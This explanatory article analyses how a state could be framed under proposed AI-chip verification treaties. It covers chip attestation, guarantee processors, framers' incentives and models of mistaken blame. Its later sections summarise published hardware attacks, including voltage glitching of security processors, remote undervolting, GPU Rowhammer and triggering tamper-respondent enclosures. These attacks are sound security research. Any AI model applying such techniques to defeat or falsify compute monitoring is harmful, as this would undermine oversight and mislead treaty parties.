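# Framing a State for Breaking an AI Treaty by Tampering with Its Chips

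## What would it mean to frame a state through its own AI chips?

Researchers have proposed treaties that would limit what states may do with large numbers of AI chips. Under several of these proposals, the chips would send signed messages reporting whether a state is complying. Framing a state would mean deliberately causing an incriminating report, so that the state takes the blame for a violation it neither committed nor ordered. No such treaty is in force, and no case of such framing is known. The subject is therefore the mechanisms that have been proposed or prototyped, and what a rival, an outside state or an insider could do with them.

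In a hypothetical case, a treaty forbids any training run above a set size unless the other parties have approved it. The organisation that monitors the treaty receives a message from a government data centre in a member state, reporting a training run far over the limit. The message has a valid signature from a security processor attached to the chips there. The government says it ran nothing. Its engineers can produce logs with no such job in them, but a government that had cheated would produce clean logs too. The monitoring organisation has to weigh a valid signature against a denial that a guilty government could make just as easily, and the other parties want to know whether to keep holding back their own training.

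### What a treaty would limit, and why chips would do the reporting

Most proposals regulate AI through computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and describes their usual starting point, a compute threshold. Violations become possible above this amount of computing, so everything above it needs checking. The threshold can be a total number of arithmetic operations or a processing speed. The proposals differ on what should happen above it. Four of the eight would require an authority's approval before a large training run, and four include a switch that can disable the chips. Other rules apply to the finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a state may deploy a powerful model widely only after tests of how much it would increase access to weapons of mass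 destruction.

Chips appeal to treaty designers for some of the reasons that uranium did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy from April 2026, points out that both can be counted, are expensive to produce, and come from a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the advanced processors. Unlike uranium, however, chips give off no radiation for a detector to pick up at a border. An inspector in a data centre can count the chips, but compliance depends on what they have been computing, and no government wants a rival's inspectors reading its models, data and code.

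A chip that checked its own use and sent out only a short signed result would avoid both problems. Baker and colleagues rate built-in chip features as the option that gives the most transparency into what chips do, but say these features have unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that the parties do not trust. They treat chip features as one of six layers of verification, alongside devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include on-chip verification and seven include on-site inspectors. An accused state could contest a chip's report with power records, camera footage and inspectors' notes, because these do not depend on the chip's own keys or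 firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip).

The most developed design for checking treaty compliance in the chip hardware is the guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor can check the data and instructions going in and out against a rule, for instance that no model trained on these chips has used more than a certain amount of computing, and sign the result without disclosing the model. A verdict is a signed statement that the chip's use did or did not comply with a treaty rule. The design would be open source so that every party could audit it, and a group of states could jointly set the rules.

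### Where matters stand in December 2026

Diplomacy has not yet reached this point. In late September the United States and China agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its agenda is to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That falls well short of mutual inspection. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

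The broadest recent call came on 30 November, when British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain would try to bring about during its G20 presidency in 2027. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The list includes no limit on computing and no role for chips, although Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the effort needs the United States and China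 to join.

The technology is not ready either. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the technical tools would let the data centres turn back on. If that is right, data centres would need passing reports from their chips to stay on, and a state whose chips stopped passing could lose the use of them. Some of the tools may arrive before any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks built to enforce export controls could serve as a trial for wider agreements.

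### How a chip proves what it is

Any verdict rests on attestation, a more basic exchange in which a chip sends a signed message containing its identity and the firmware or configuration it is running. AI chips on sale today do this. Nvidia introduced its version with the H100 generation so that a customer who rents a chip in someone else's data centre can check that the chip is genuine before sending it private data. Nvidia publishes only an outline of the scheme, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the rest by intercepting reports and certificates on a machine with eight H100s.

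An attestation protocol normally starts with a challenge. The verifier, the party checking the chip, sends it a fresh random number, which the chip must include in the report it signs. Without this step, anyone could record a good report and send it again later.

The chip then supplies measurements of itself. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of software or a group of settings that changes if anything in the original does. The H100's report has room for 64 measurements and also includes a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions.

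The chip signs its reports with a key derived from a secret number that Nvidia burns into fuses in the silicon during manufacture. This number, the device key, is unique to each chip, and Gu and colleagues conclude that only one security engine inside the chip can read it. The chip mixes the device key with measurements of its firmware to derive the signing key, called the attestation key, so a chip that starts up with different firmware signs with a different key.

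To rely on a signature, a verifier must know whose key made it. Certificates provide this information by tying a public key to its owner in a signed statement. Nvidia's chain has five certificates. The lowest is for the attestation key and is signed with the device key. The next identifies the device and is signed by the Nvidia authority that provisioned it. The third is for that authority, the fourth is for the chip model, and the last is the root certificate, for the root key on which trust in every device depends. The chip supplies the lowest two, and the driver software on the machine supplies the other three. Because someone may have corrupted the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy.

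The last two checks use Nvidia's servers. First, the verifier queries an online service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, meaning that they should no longer be trusted. Then it downloads a signed file of reference values, the measurements that approved firmware should produce, and compares them with those in the report. If any measurement differs, the verifier treats the chip as not being in its expected state. If both checks pass, the customer can start using the chip.

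A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running approved firmware in an approved configuration, but not what the chip is being used for. The chip runs the same firmware and produces the same measurements whether it is serving a chatbot or training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues list the missing step as an open research problem. A verifier who can trust the system software would still have to work out what code is running on top of it and where the model and data are, even when the operator is trying to hide this. Nvidia's scheme therefore does not show whether a chip's use complies with a treaty, and a treaty would need a guarantee processor or something like it to determine that.

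Some of its parts would also need different owners. A single American company, Nvidia, holds the root key, answers the revocation queries and publishes the reference values. A cloud customer can accept that, but China, or any state that expected to be accused one day, would have reason to object, especially since outsiders cannot fully inspect the scheme. Gu and colleagues could not determine for certain which of two engines inside the chip performs the attestation, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents.

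### A false verdict and an attestation failure

Someone could try to frame a state by producing either a false verdict or an attestation failure. A false verdict is a properly signed message that reports a violation the state did not commit. An attestation failure is a report that is missing, malformed, wrongly signed or inconsistent with the reference values. Either would reach the monitoring body as an alarm, but one is much harder to produce than the other.

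To pass every check just described, a false verdict needs the current random number, a valid signature, certificates that lead up to the root, and measurements that match approved firmware. The framer must therefore either compromise the signing, by obtaining a key or inducing a chip to sign what it should not, or leave the cryptography alone and control what the chip measures. In the second case, the guarantee processor works as designed and signs an accurate record of misleading inputs or of a forbidden job that the framer has run.

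An attestation failure takes much less, because the checks form a conjunction:

accept = fresh number AND valid signature AND valid certificates AND no revocation AND matching measurements

If any term on the right is false, the whole expression is false, so a framer who can cut a network link, corrupt a chip's stored firmware, or get a certificate revoked without cause doesn't need a key. Some of the terms also depend on machines outside the accused state. If the revocation service stops responding, or the file of reference values lacks the newest firmware version, untouched chips will stop passing, and the host (the state whose chips are monitored) may be unable to find out why.

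Designers of chip security know about this and have mostly set it aside. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's scheme assumes an attacker who can control the machine's operating system, load other firmware onto the GPU, and even pull the GPU out of its slot. The scheme aims to stop such an attacker from reading or altering protected data. It does not guarantee that the chip will stay available, and an attacker who controls the machine can deny service at will. That is the right choice for the cloud customer, because a chip that fails its check merely receives no data, but under a treaty a failed check would itself amount to an accusation against the state.

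The guarantee processor has the same property in a stronger form. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, any attempt to open the enclosure wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the verdicts, and an optional setting would also destroy the chip. This defends well against forgery because an attempted forgery becomes an attestation failure, but a saboteur with no interest in the key could trigger the wipe deliberately. The design keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which doesn't stop someone with physical access to the chip. Firmware updates are another weak point. The processor could require new firmware at set intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrived, so anyone able to delay an update could idle a data centre.

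How much a framer gains by merely causing a failure depends on the treaty's rules. On its face, a missing report supports a weaker charge than a signed verdict does. But Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation when a party does not cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could make non-cooperation itself an offence. Without such a rule, a cheating state could unplug its chips and claim a fault. The same rule would also let a framer who can only break things achieve much of what a false verdict would. This looks like the hardest trade-off in the subject, and better cryptography does not remove it.

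Chance failures, however, make framing harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt data centre holds about 10,000 chips of the H100 class. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each of the five checks works 99.9 per cent of the time and that they fail independently. A report then passes with probability 0.999⁵, or about 99.5 per cent, so if every chip reports once a day, the site produces around 50 failures daily without any tampering. A monitoring body could not treat each of those as a breach and would have to set some tolerance. A framer would have to cause enough failures, or failures at a suspicious enough moment, to exceed it.

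### Four explanations for one alarm

When an alarm does go beyond the tolerance, the monitoring body has four explanations to consider.

| Explanation | Did a forbidden run take place? | Did the state order or knowingly allow it? | Did someone want the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine cheating | Yes, or the state disabled chips to hide one | Yes | No |
| Ordinary fault | No | No | No |
| Framing | Usually not | No | Yes |
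| Unauthorised run | Yes | No | No |

In the invented case, genuine cheating would mean the government ordered the run and hoped the guarantee processor would miss it. An ordinary fault might be a software error that counted several permitted jobs as one large one. Both are familiar from other kinds of monitoring, and a treaty's drafters would expect them.

The unauthorised run is more awkward because the chip's report and the government's denial are both true. A company renting space in the data centre, a faction within a ministry or an intruder with a stolen password might have trained the model because they wanted it, and would have preferred not to set off an alarm. The state might well still be legally responsible for their actions under a treaty.

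Framing can take the same form. An intruder can run a real forbidden job on another state's chips just so that the chips will report it. The intruder then has a valid verdict without having stolen a key or defeated any part of the hardware. This differs from an ordinary intrusion only in its purpose, which the signed report does not record. The signature ties the report to a particular chip and its firmware, but does not show who submitted the job or on whose orders.

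### Why the literature looks the other way

Most published threat models concern a host that hides a violation, with little on a rival that invents one. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three problems, all forms of evasion: monitored chips that break the rules, new chips that never enter monitoring, and existing chips that stay hidden. They leave dispute resolution, which would include false accusations, to the institutions that would run a treaty. Baker and colleagues define an internationally effective system as one that works even against states determined to conceal non-compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) comes a little closer, warning that others could misappropriate verification mechanisms for harmful ends, but the specific danger it names is that such research could guide evaders.

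The emphasis on a cheating host is defensible, because the host owns the building, employs the guards and has years alone with the hardware, which makes it the strongest attacker a designer has to face. Much of the defence against a cheating host also protects an innocent one. If the host cannot extract a key to sign a false all-clear, an intruder will struggle to extract it to sign a false charge. But these defences do not protect an innocent host from attestation failures. Wiping keys at the first sign of tampering, blocking chips that miss an update and treating non-cooperation as guilt all make concealment harder, but each also gives a saboteur another way to raise an alarm. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. They offer this as a guard against abuse of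 power, but it would also put a human decision between a bad report and the punishment.

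## Who would gain from a false alarm, and when would it pay?

Most threat models concern a host that cheats, so they don't cover who would want an innocent host accused. Those who might want this include governments, companies and individuals, but the ones with the strongest motives mostly have the worst access to the chips.

### The possible framers

A treaty partner could want a pretext to leave the treaty or to impose sanctions. A partner that had pulled ahead since signing would be most tempted. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He argues that if a big enough lead in AI gave a lasting advantage, the leader would have no incentive to take part. A state that came to believe this after joining could withdraw, but its allies would hold it responsible for the race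 that followed. They would blame it less if the other side appeared to have cheated.

A partner can also get closer to the hardware than most outsiders can. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that rivals who build infrastructure together could hide backdoors in it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers having two blocs make the sealed enclosures for each other's chips, so that neither bloc could open the enclosures around its own. It advises against doing the same with the guarantee processor, because one bloc could build in a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips.

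A state outside the treaty might want to cause a dispute between two rivals inside it. If the outsider has its own AI programme, it benefits from the treaty's limits on its competitors, so it would gain more from a dispute that ended in sanctions on one of them than from the treaty's collapse, which would free both to race. It has no right to enter anyone's data centre, so it would have to break in remotely, recruit someone inside or tamper with the chips before delivery.

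The company that holds the root key, or the state where it is based, would have much less need to break in, because that key is used to authenticate every chip. A manufacturer caught using the key against a customer would probably lose its foreign business, so it seems more likely to do this on its own government's orders than out of commercial rivalry.

Insiders have the best physical access. A dissident technician might want to embarrass the government, and a bribed one might not care what the alarm was for. Aarne and Petrie propose background checks on factory staff to look for links to intelligence agencies. The same worry applies to data centre staff.

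The monitoring body's own staff would have access too. Under Aarne and Petrie's proposals, its representatives would watch production on site, perhaps with one person from each major bloc, and would approve any change to the design that certain machines can produce. These powers are meant to stop a dishonest manufacturer, but an official could secretly work for a home government, take a bribe, or be so certain that a state was cheating that they fabricate the missing proof.

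The most plausible framing therefore involves a government with a motive and an insider it has recruited. Tampering at the factory would be harder to direct at a particular state if devices were assigned to customers at random, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. Testing, however, would be less likely to catch a framer than an evader. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive testing of about one finished device in 1,000, which would give a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. An evader needs many such devices to train a large model secretly, but a framer might need only ten that sign false verdicts, and the chance of sampling at least one of those is about 1 per cent.

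The accused state can also gain by falsely claiming that it was framed. A state caught cheating has little to lose by making this claim, which is more believable when there are more plausible framers. A state that planned to cheat could even provoke false alarms in its own chips beforehand, so that the monitoring body got used to dismissing them.

### How one alarm could end a treaty

Whether an alarm is worth raising depends on how the other parties would respond. Aarne and Petrie analyse this with a simple model of two rival blocs, each of which can keep the agreement or secretly break it. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and measure everything else against it:

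- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it was the first to break the agreement.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A state that breaks the agreement can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and cooperation holds as long as this is worth less than cooperating:

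U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1. Multiplying the value of winning by the probability of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so the agreement is stable if P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A state would have to be roughly three-quarters sure of winning before cheating looked worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make such confidence very unlikely, because the other side could respond before the cheater gained much of a lead. If the value of winning rises from 1.5 to 2, the threshold falls to about 0.56.

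Every detected violation in this model is real. Aarne and Petrie assume that once one side detects a breach, it abandons its own restrictions and an open race begins. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real states would see many suspicious acts that fell short of a clear violation. But if states behaved as the model assumes, anyone able to raise a believable alarm could end the treaty.

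The same figures give a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose a false alarm sets both blocs racing from level positions, so that each has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, about a third less than the treaty was worth to it. The inequality does not include an outside state's gains and losses, so an outsider can still have a reason to break up a treaty that is stable between its members.

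Fear of framing would also make real cheating more attractive. If both blocs expected a 20 per cent chance that a false alarm would end the treaty anyway, cooperation would be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.675 = 0.935 instead of 1. With the payoff from cheating unchanged, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.69. This shift is modest, but it would grow if states expected more alarms.

Framing another state may have an advantage over cheating for a treaty partner. If the accused state had to switch off its chips during an investigation while the framer's kept running, the framer would start the race ahead. Its chance of winning could then exceed 0.74, even if an ordinary breach would have given it a chance close to 0.5.

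How fast the agreement collapsed would depend on its type. Aarne and Petrie distinguish treaties that only verify what chips do from those in which the chips block forbidden work. Under a verification-only treaty, both sides own many unrestricted chips and could use them for forbidden work as soon as trust failed. Chips that enforce the rules would slow this down. But an alarm suggesting that one side had bypassed the restrictions could be more frightening, because the accuser's own chips would still be restricted.

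### Weighing the gain against exposure

Aarne and Petrie's inequality describes a state deciding whether to cheat. A similar condition can describe someone deciding whether to frame a state. It is this reference's own and leaves out a good deal, including the cost of the operation. Framing pays when:

chance of being believed × gain > chance of exposure × loss

Suppose a framer would gain 10 units from a successful framing and lose 40 if exposed. Framing is then worthwhile only if the alarm is more than four times as likely to be believed as the framer is to be exposed. If the alarm has a 60 per cent chance of being believed, for example, the chance of exposure must be below 15 per cent.

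These two chances need not add up to 100 per cent. Investigators might clear the accused state without learning who raised the alarm. The framer would then have wasted some effort but would suffer no penalty. Clearing an innocent state therefore does less to discourage framing than finding the culprit would.

The loss also varies between framers. A treaty partner could lose the treaty and its allies' trust, while an outside state has no treaty rights to lose. A technician risks prison, but the government that paid the technician may be able to deny everything. A cheating state that falsely claims it was framed may lose almost nothing more, because it already faces punishment for the violation.

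Under this condition, harsher sanctions deter cheating but also give a rival more reason to frame a state. If a treaty doubles its sanctions and the rival's gain from seeing them imposed rises from 10 to 20, belief needs to be only twice as likely as exposure. Automatic sanctions help the framer further, because punishment follows every alarm whether or not anyone believes it, so the chance of success is close to 1. With the original gain of 10 and loss of 40, framing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below 25 per cent. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as closer inspection, which would give a framer less to gain from the alarm alone.

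### What formal models of blame leave out

Political scientists and economists have studied mistaken blame more rigorously, mainly for cyberattacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack happened and who did it, and decides whom to punish. The defender gains from punishing the guilty party but loses on balance from punishing an innocent one.

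They prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because the defender blames that attacker more readily for whatever happens and suspects the rest less. They also prove that better detection can lead to more attacks. In one of their examples, Iran will not retaliate unless it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected third look as if they came from Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer be sure enough about either country to retaliate, so both attack whenever they can.

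Chip monitoring could have the same problem. A system that caught more forbidden runs without showing who ordered them would produce more alarms, with less confidence about who was responsible for each. But reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model, because each remaining alarm is better evidence of guilt.

In an extension, Baliga and colleagues let one attacker imitate the others. It prefers to imitate states that are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify. They cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which, according to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses. By this logic, a state already suspected of breaking an AI treaty would be the obvious one to frame. Its chips' signatures would also make them very easy to identify. But the same reputation can protect a guilty state.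 When investigators traced the GhostNet spying network to China in 2009, they could not rule out that another country was operating from Chinese territory to mislead them.

The model does not cover framing itself, because it assumes that no attacker gains or loses when the defender punishes another, and that the defender never benefits from punishing an innocent party. The Russian operation fits these assumptions, because its main purpose was the attack and the North Korean disguise helped to hide the source. But someone who frames a state under an AI treaty wants that state to be punished, and a partner looking for a pretext wants to impose the punishment. These assumptions are also why Baliga and colleagues can prove that adding a more destructive means of retaliation always improves deterrence. In their model, it only gives attackers more to fear, whereas a framer can hope to direct it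 at someone else.

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, ask when a victim should accuse a suspect. The suspect may or may not be vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, and the victim may not know which. An uncertain victim should accuse if its estimate of the chance that the suspect is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n) / (g + C)

where C is the cost of blaming a suspect that is not vulnerable, n is the cost of doing nothing and g is the gain from blaming one that is. With made-up values of C = 6, n = 1 and g = 4, the victim should accuse if it is more than 50 per cent confident. If public anger raises the cost of doing nothing from 1 to 4, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. A framer who leaked an alarm to the press could therefore bring about an accusation that the evidence alone would not have justified.

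Edwards and colleagues also show how an accident or a third party can break a peace that both sides would otherwise have kept. For this to happen, the victim must wrongly believe that the other side attacked and have reason to accuse it, and the accused must then have reason to strike back. In their model, better attribution by one side rarely benefits the victim, and very unequal abilities can raise the risk of conflict, although improvement on both sides could make peace more stable. They explicitly exclude cases in which the accuser knows that the accused is innocent, so the model does not cover a treaty partner looking for a pretext. Better information of its own would not stop such a partner.

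### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists worried about a deliberate version of this third-party problem. In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other, as a chemical catalyst starts a reaction and comes out unchanged. According to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, they mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would set off a major nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. By the early 1960s there was already a literature on the idea, including Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962).

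Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that accidents and mischief start wars only if they lead somebody to decide to fight, and that the danger comes from believing there is no time to wait. A country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack could spend a few minutes checking whether an alarm was real. Its enemy, knowing this, would also have less reason to panic.

Under an AI treaty, the equivalent of a surviving missile force would be the ability to catch up after a delay. A state that could wait two weeks without losing the race would have time to ask for power records and send inspectors, but one that expected to lose by waiting would be easy to provoke. There may be some time to investigate because, as Daley points out, a large training run can leave evidence before the model is finished. But if the alarm came only after someone had copied the finished model,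 there would be very little time left.

Schelling also saw that backing down could be difficult. If two powers go on alert after an accident, neither wants to relax first, even when both know it was an accident. He suggested that they might temporarily accept surveillance they would normally refuse. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that really has broken an AI agreement could win back trust by allowing more intrusive inspections for a time. An innocent state could do the same, though it would find it hard to prove that it had no secret data centre elsewhere.

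The Modern War Institute article describes another variant, in which an attacker strikes two states and convinces each that the other is responsible. Simultaneous alarms from chips in two rival countries might have the same effect. Each government would know that it had not cheated and might conclude that the other had cheated and framed it. They might equally suspect a third party, but only if they shared what they knew with each other.

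### Why framing may be unlikely

No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) acknowledges that many strategists considered the idea unworkable, but he argues that new technology has made it more plausible. The known false-flag operations are also weak evidence for framing, because in cases like the Olympic attack the disguise served another aim. A government that framed a nuclear-armed rival would risk a grave confrontation for an uncertain result.

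It would also have easier options, since arms-control treaties usually let a party withdraw after giving notice. A partner that wanted a better excuse could exploit real doubts instead of inventing evidence. Daley gives an example from the nuclear test-ban debate. Opponents of a ban correctly pointed out that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Opponents of an AI treaty could treat every unexplained attestation failure the same way.

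Lying and leaking also take little effort. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations and report them to the international body, so a partner could pass on a false tip without touching a chip. In 2016 a website published an invented story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction.

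A denial worked there because nothing supported the story. A verdict signed by the accused state's own chips would be much harder to dismiss, which is the main reason anyone might pay for tampering when lying is so cheap. But tampering is expensive mostly when the goal is to forge a verdict, since attestation failures are much cheaper to cause.

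## Could physical tampering or a compromised supply chain set off a false alarm?

Both physical tampering and a compromised supply chain could set off a false alarm, most easily by causing an attestation failure. Researchers have repeatedly crashed protected processors and have destroyed one by remote command. Making such a processor sign a particular false statement is much harder. Guarantee processors exist only as proposals and early prototypes, so the best evidence comes from graphics chips and from the security processors in ordinary servers.

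### Making a chip err

Fault injection means disturbing a chip's power, clock or surroundings to cause an error. A chip computes correctly only within certain limits of voltage, timing and temperature. If the voltage drops too low for an instant, the chip may skip an instruction or misread a value, and a security check may pass when it should have failed. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) sorts the common methods by how invasive they are. An attacker can vary the voltage, clock or temperature, or aim an electromagnetic pulse at the chip, without opening it. Lasers and ion beams can target a precise spot but are more invasive.

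AMD's server chips contain a small security processor that starts first, checks the firmware and signs attestation reports. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, lowered its voltage for an instant while it was checking a key, which made it accept firmware they had written. They needed physical access to the server and about $40 of equipment, and succeeded on all three generations of chips that then had this protection. Preparing one of the servers took them less than four hours. After tuning, between one in 500 and one in 800 attempts worked, and the average wait for a success was 13.5 to 46.5 minutes, depending on the generation. When an attempt failed, the processor rejected the altered firmware or crashed, and the equipment reset it and tried again.

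The attack left wires soldered to the circuit board and a small controller inside the case, and it slowed start-up. The attestation reports contained no trace of it and still passed a customer's checks. *faulTPM* (2023) extended the attack to AMD's consumer chips and laptops, using readily available parts and no soldering.

Some fault injection works remotely. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a separate small computer that lets administrators run the machine from elsewhere. Chen and Oswald (2023) showed in *PMFault* that an attacker with full control of the operating system on a widely used Supermicro server board could use this controller to change the main processor's voltage. Lowering the voltage caused errors inside the protected areas that Intel's processors set aside for sensitive computations. Raising it to 2.84 volts permanently destroyed a processor whose maximum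 was 1.52. Intel's attestation does not cover the controller's firmware, so it could not reveal that someone had altered the controller. Supermicro's next generation of boards blocks the attack by checking that firmware and filtering voltage commands.

Other attacks need only permission to run a program. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this to take control of an Nvidia workstation GPU's memory and then of the whole machine. They had to place a particular piece of the GPU's bookkeeping data where they knew a bit would flip, because random flips were not enough. They also assumed that the GPU's error correction was off, and they knew of no such attack on the type of memory used in large AI chips.

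Four months later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame error correction on the same model. Error correction repairs a single flipped bit. If two bits flip in the same small block of memory, it detects the error but cannot repair it, so it stops the GPU. Three flips can pass unnoticed. Across four models, the researchers found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips. With error correction on, the one model they could test crashed about once an hour and needed a reset each time. But the GPU kept running for about a hundredth of a second after detecting a double flip, which was long enough to exploit the corrupted data and take control. An investigator would find traces, because the GPU counts corrected errors and permanently retires damaged rows, but both records would look much like those of failing memory.

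### Stopping a report or choosing a verdict

In most of these experiments, disrupting a chip was easier than controlling it. A framer who wants an attestation failure can use any error that stops the chip from reporting. To produce a false verdict, the framer must make the guarantee processor fail in one particular way and then continue normally, so that it signs the false result with the correct key. *GlitchLab* (2026), which studies voltage faults on small embedded devices, describes an attacker who looks first for a useful fault and then for settings that reproduce it reliably. Buhren and Krachenfels had to tune their attack to each processor they tried, so a framer might have to repeat the search for reliable settings on each chip.

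A random error could also produce a false verdict if it changed a leading digit in a chip's running total of computation. The total might then exceed the treaty limit, and the chip would sign the false total. But the number would probably be absurd compared with the totals from neighbouring chips, and engineers would recognise it as a fault.

Designers can make such errors rarer by having the processor repeat important checks and compare the results. Buhren and Krachenfels also discuss circuits that detect a sudden voltage drop and shut the system down. The shutdown would prevent a false verdict, but it would also stop the chip from reporting.

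A framer may find it easier to control what the guarantee processor measures than to disturb the processor itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that measurements are more trustworthy if made inside the sealed enclosure. A guarantee processor added to an existing server might have to rely on power readings, or on data that passes through several other components. Someone who tampered with one of those components could make an idle chip appear busy. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a cheat might disguise a forbidden job so that the checking software classified it as permitted. A framer could do the reverse, designing a harmless job that the software classified as forbidden. This would require access to the chips and a good knowledge of the rules, but no tampering. If someone had kept a copy of the job, investigators could later run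 it on another machine and see the same mistake.

A framer who only makes chips fail doesn't create very incriminating evidence, because a monitoring body might attribute a few dead processors or worn memory rows to age. To suggest cheating, the failures would have to happen at a suspicious time or look like the host's own tampering.

### When the enclosure provides the trigger

Sealed enclosures make the second of these much easier. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call an enclosure tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has interfered with it. A tamper-respondent enclosure reacts to the interference, for example by deleting its keys. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says either kind would be hard to fit to AI chips, which need powerful cooling and fast connections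 through the enclosure's walls.

A tamper-respondent enclosure might have a fine conductive mesh in its walls, whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage and temperature, with a battery to keep them working when the device is unplugged. Each sensor could set off the response independently, so an attacker could not get in by defeating just one. This is sensible against a host that wants to reach the chip unnoticed, but an insider with a drill could take a minute to set off one sensor, which is all a framer needs.

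More accurate sensors would not solve this. Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives among their design goals, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of them could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. But when an insider drills into an enclosure, the sensor correctly detects tampering. The monitoring body would be wrong to assume that the host ordered it, but is more likely to do so when accidental alarms are rare.

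The safeguard that Petrie and colleagues propose against remote triggering may not be enough if the sensors also respond to conditions that someone can change from outside. Chen and Oswald altered a processor's voltage through a management controller, and such a change might set off a voltage sensor. A sudden cooling failure might likewise set off a temperature sensor. Both possibilities depend on how sensitive the sensors are.

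Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures that hold anything from a single chip to a full rack, and one current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs. Larger enclosures would probably be quicker to design and install, but a single drill hole in one around that rack could stop all 72 GPUs from reporting.

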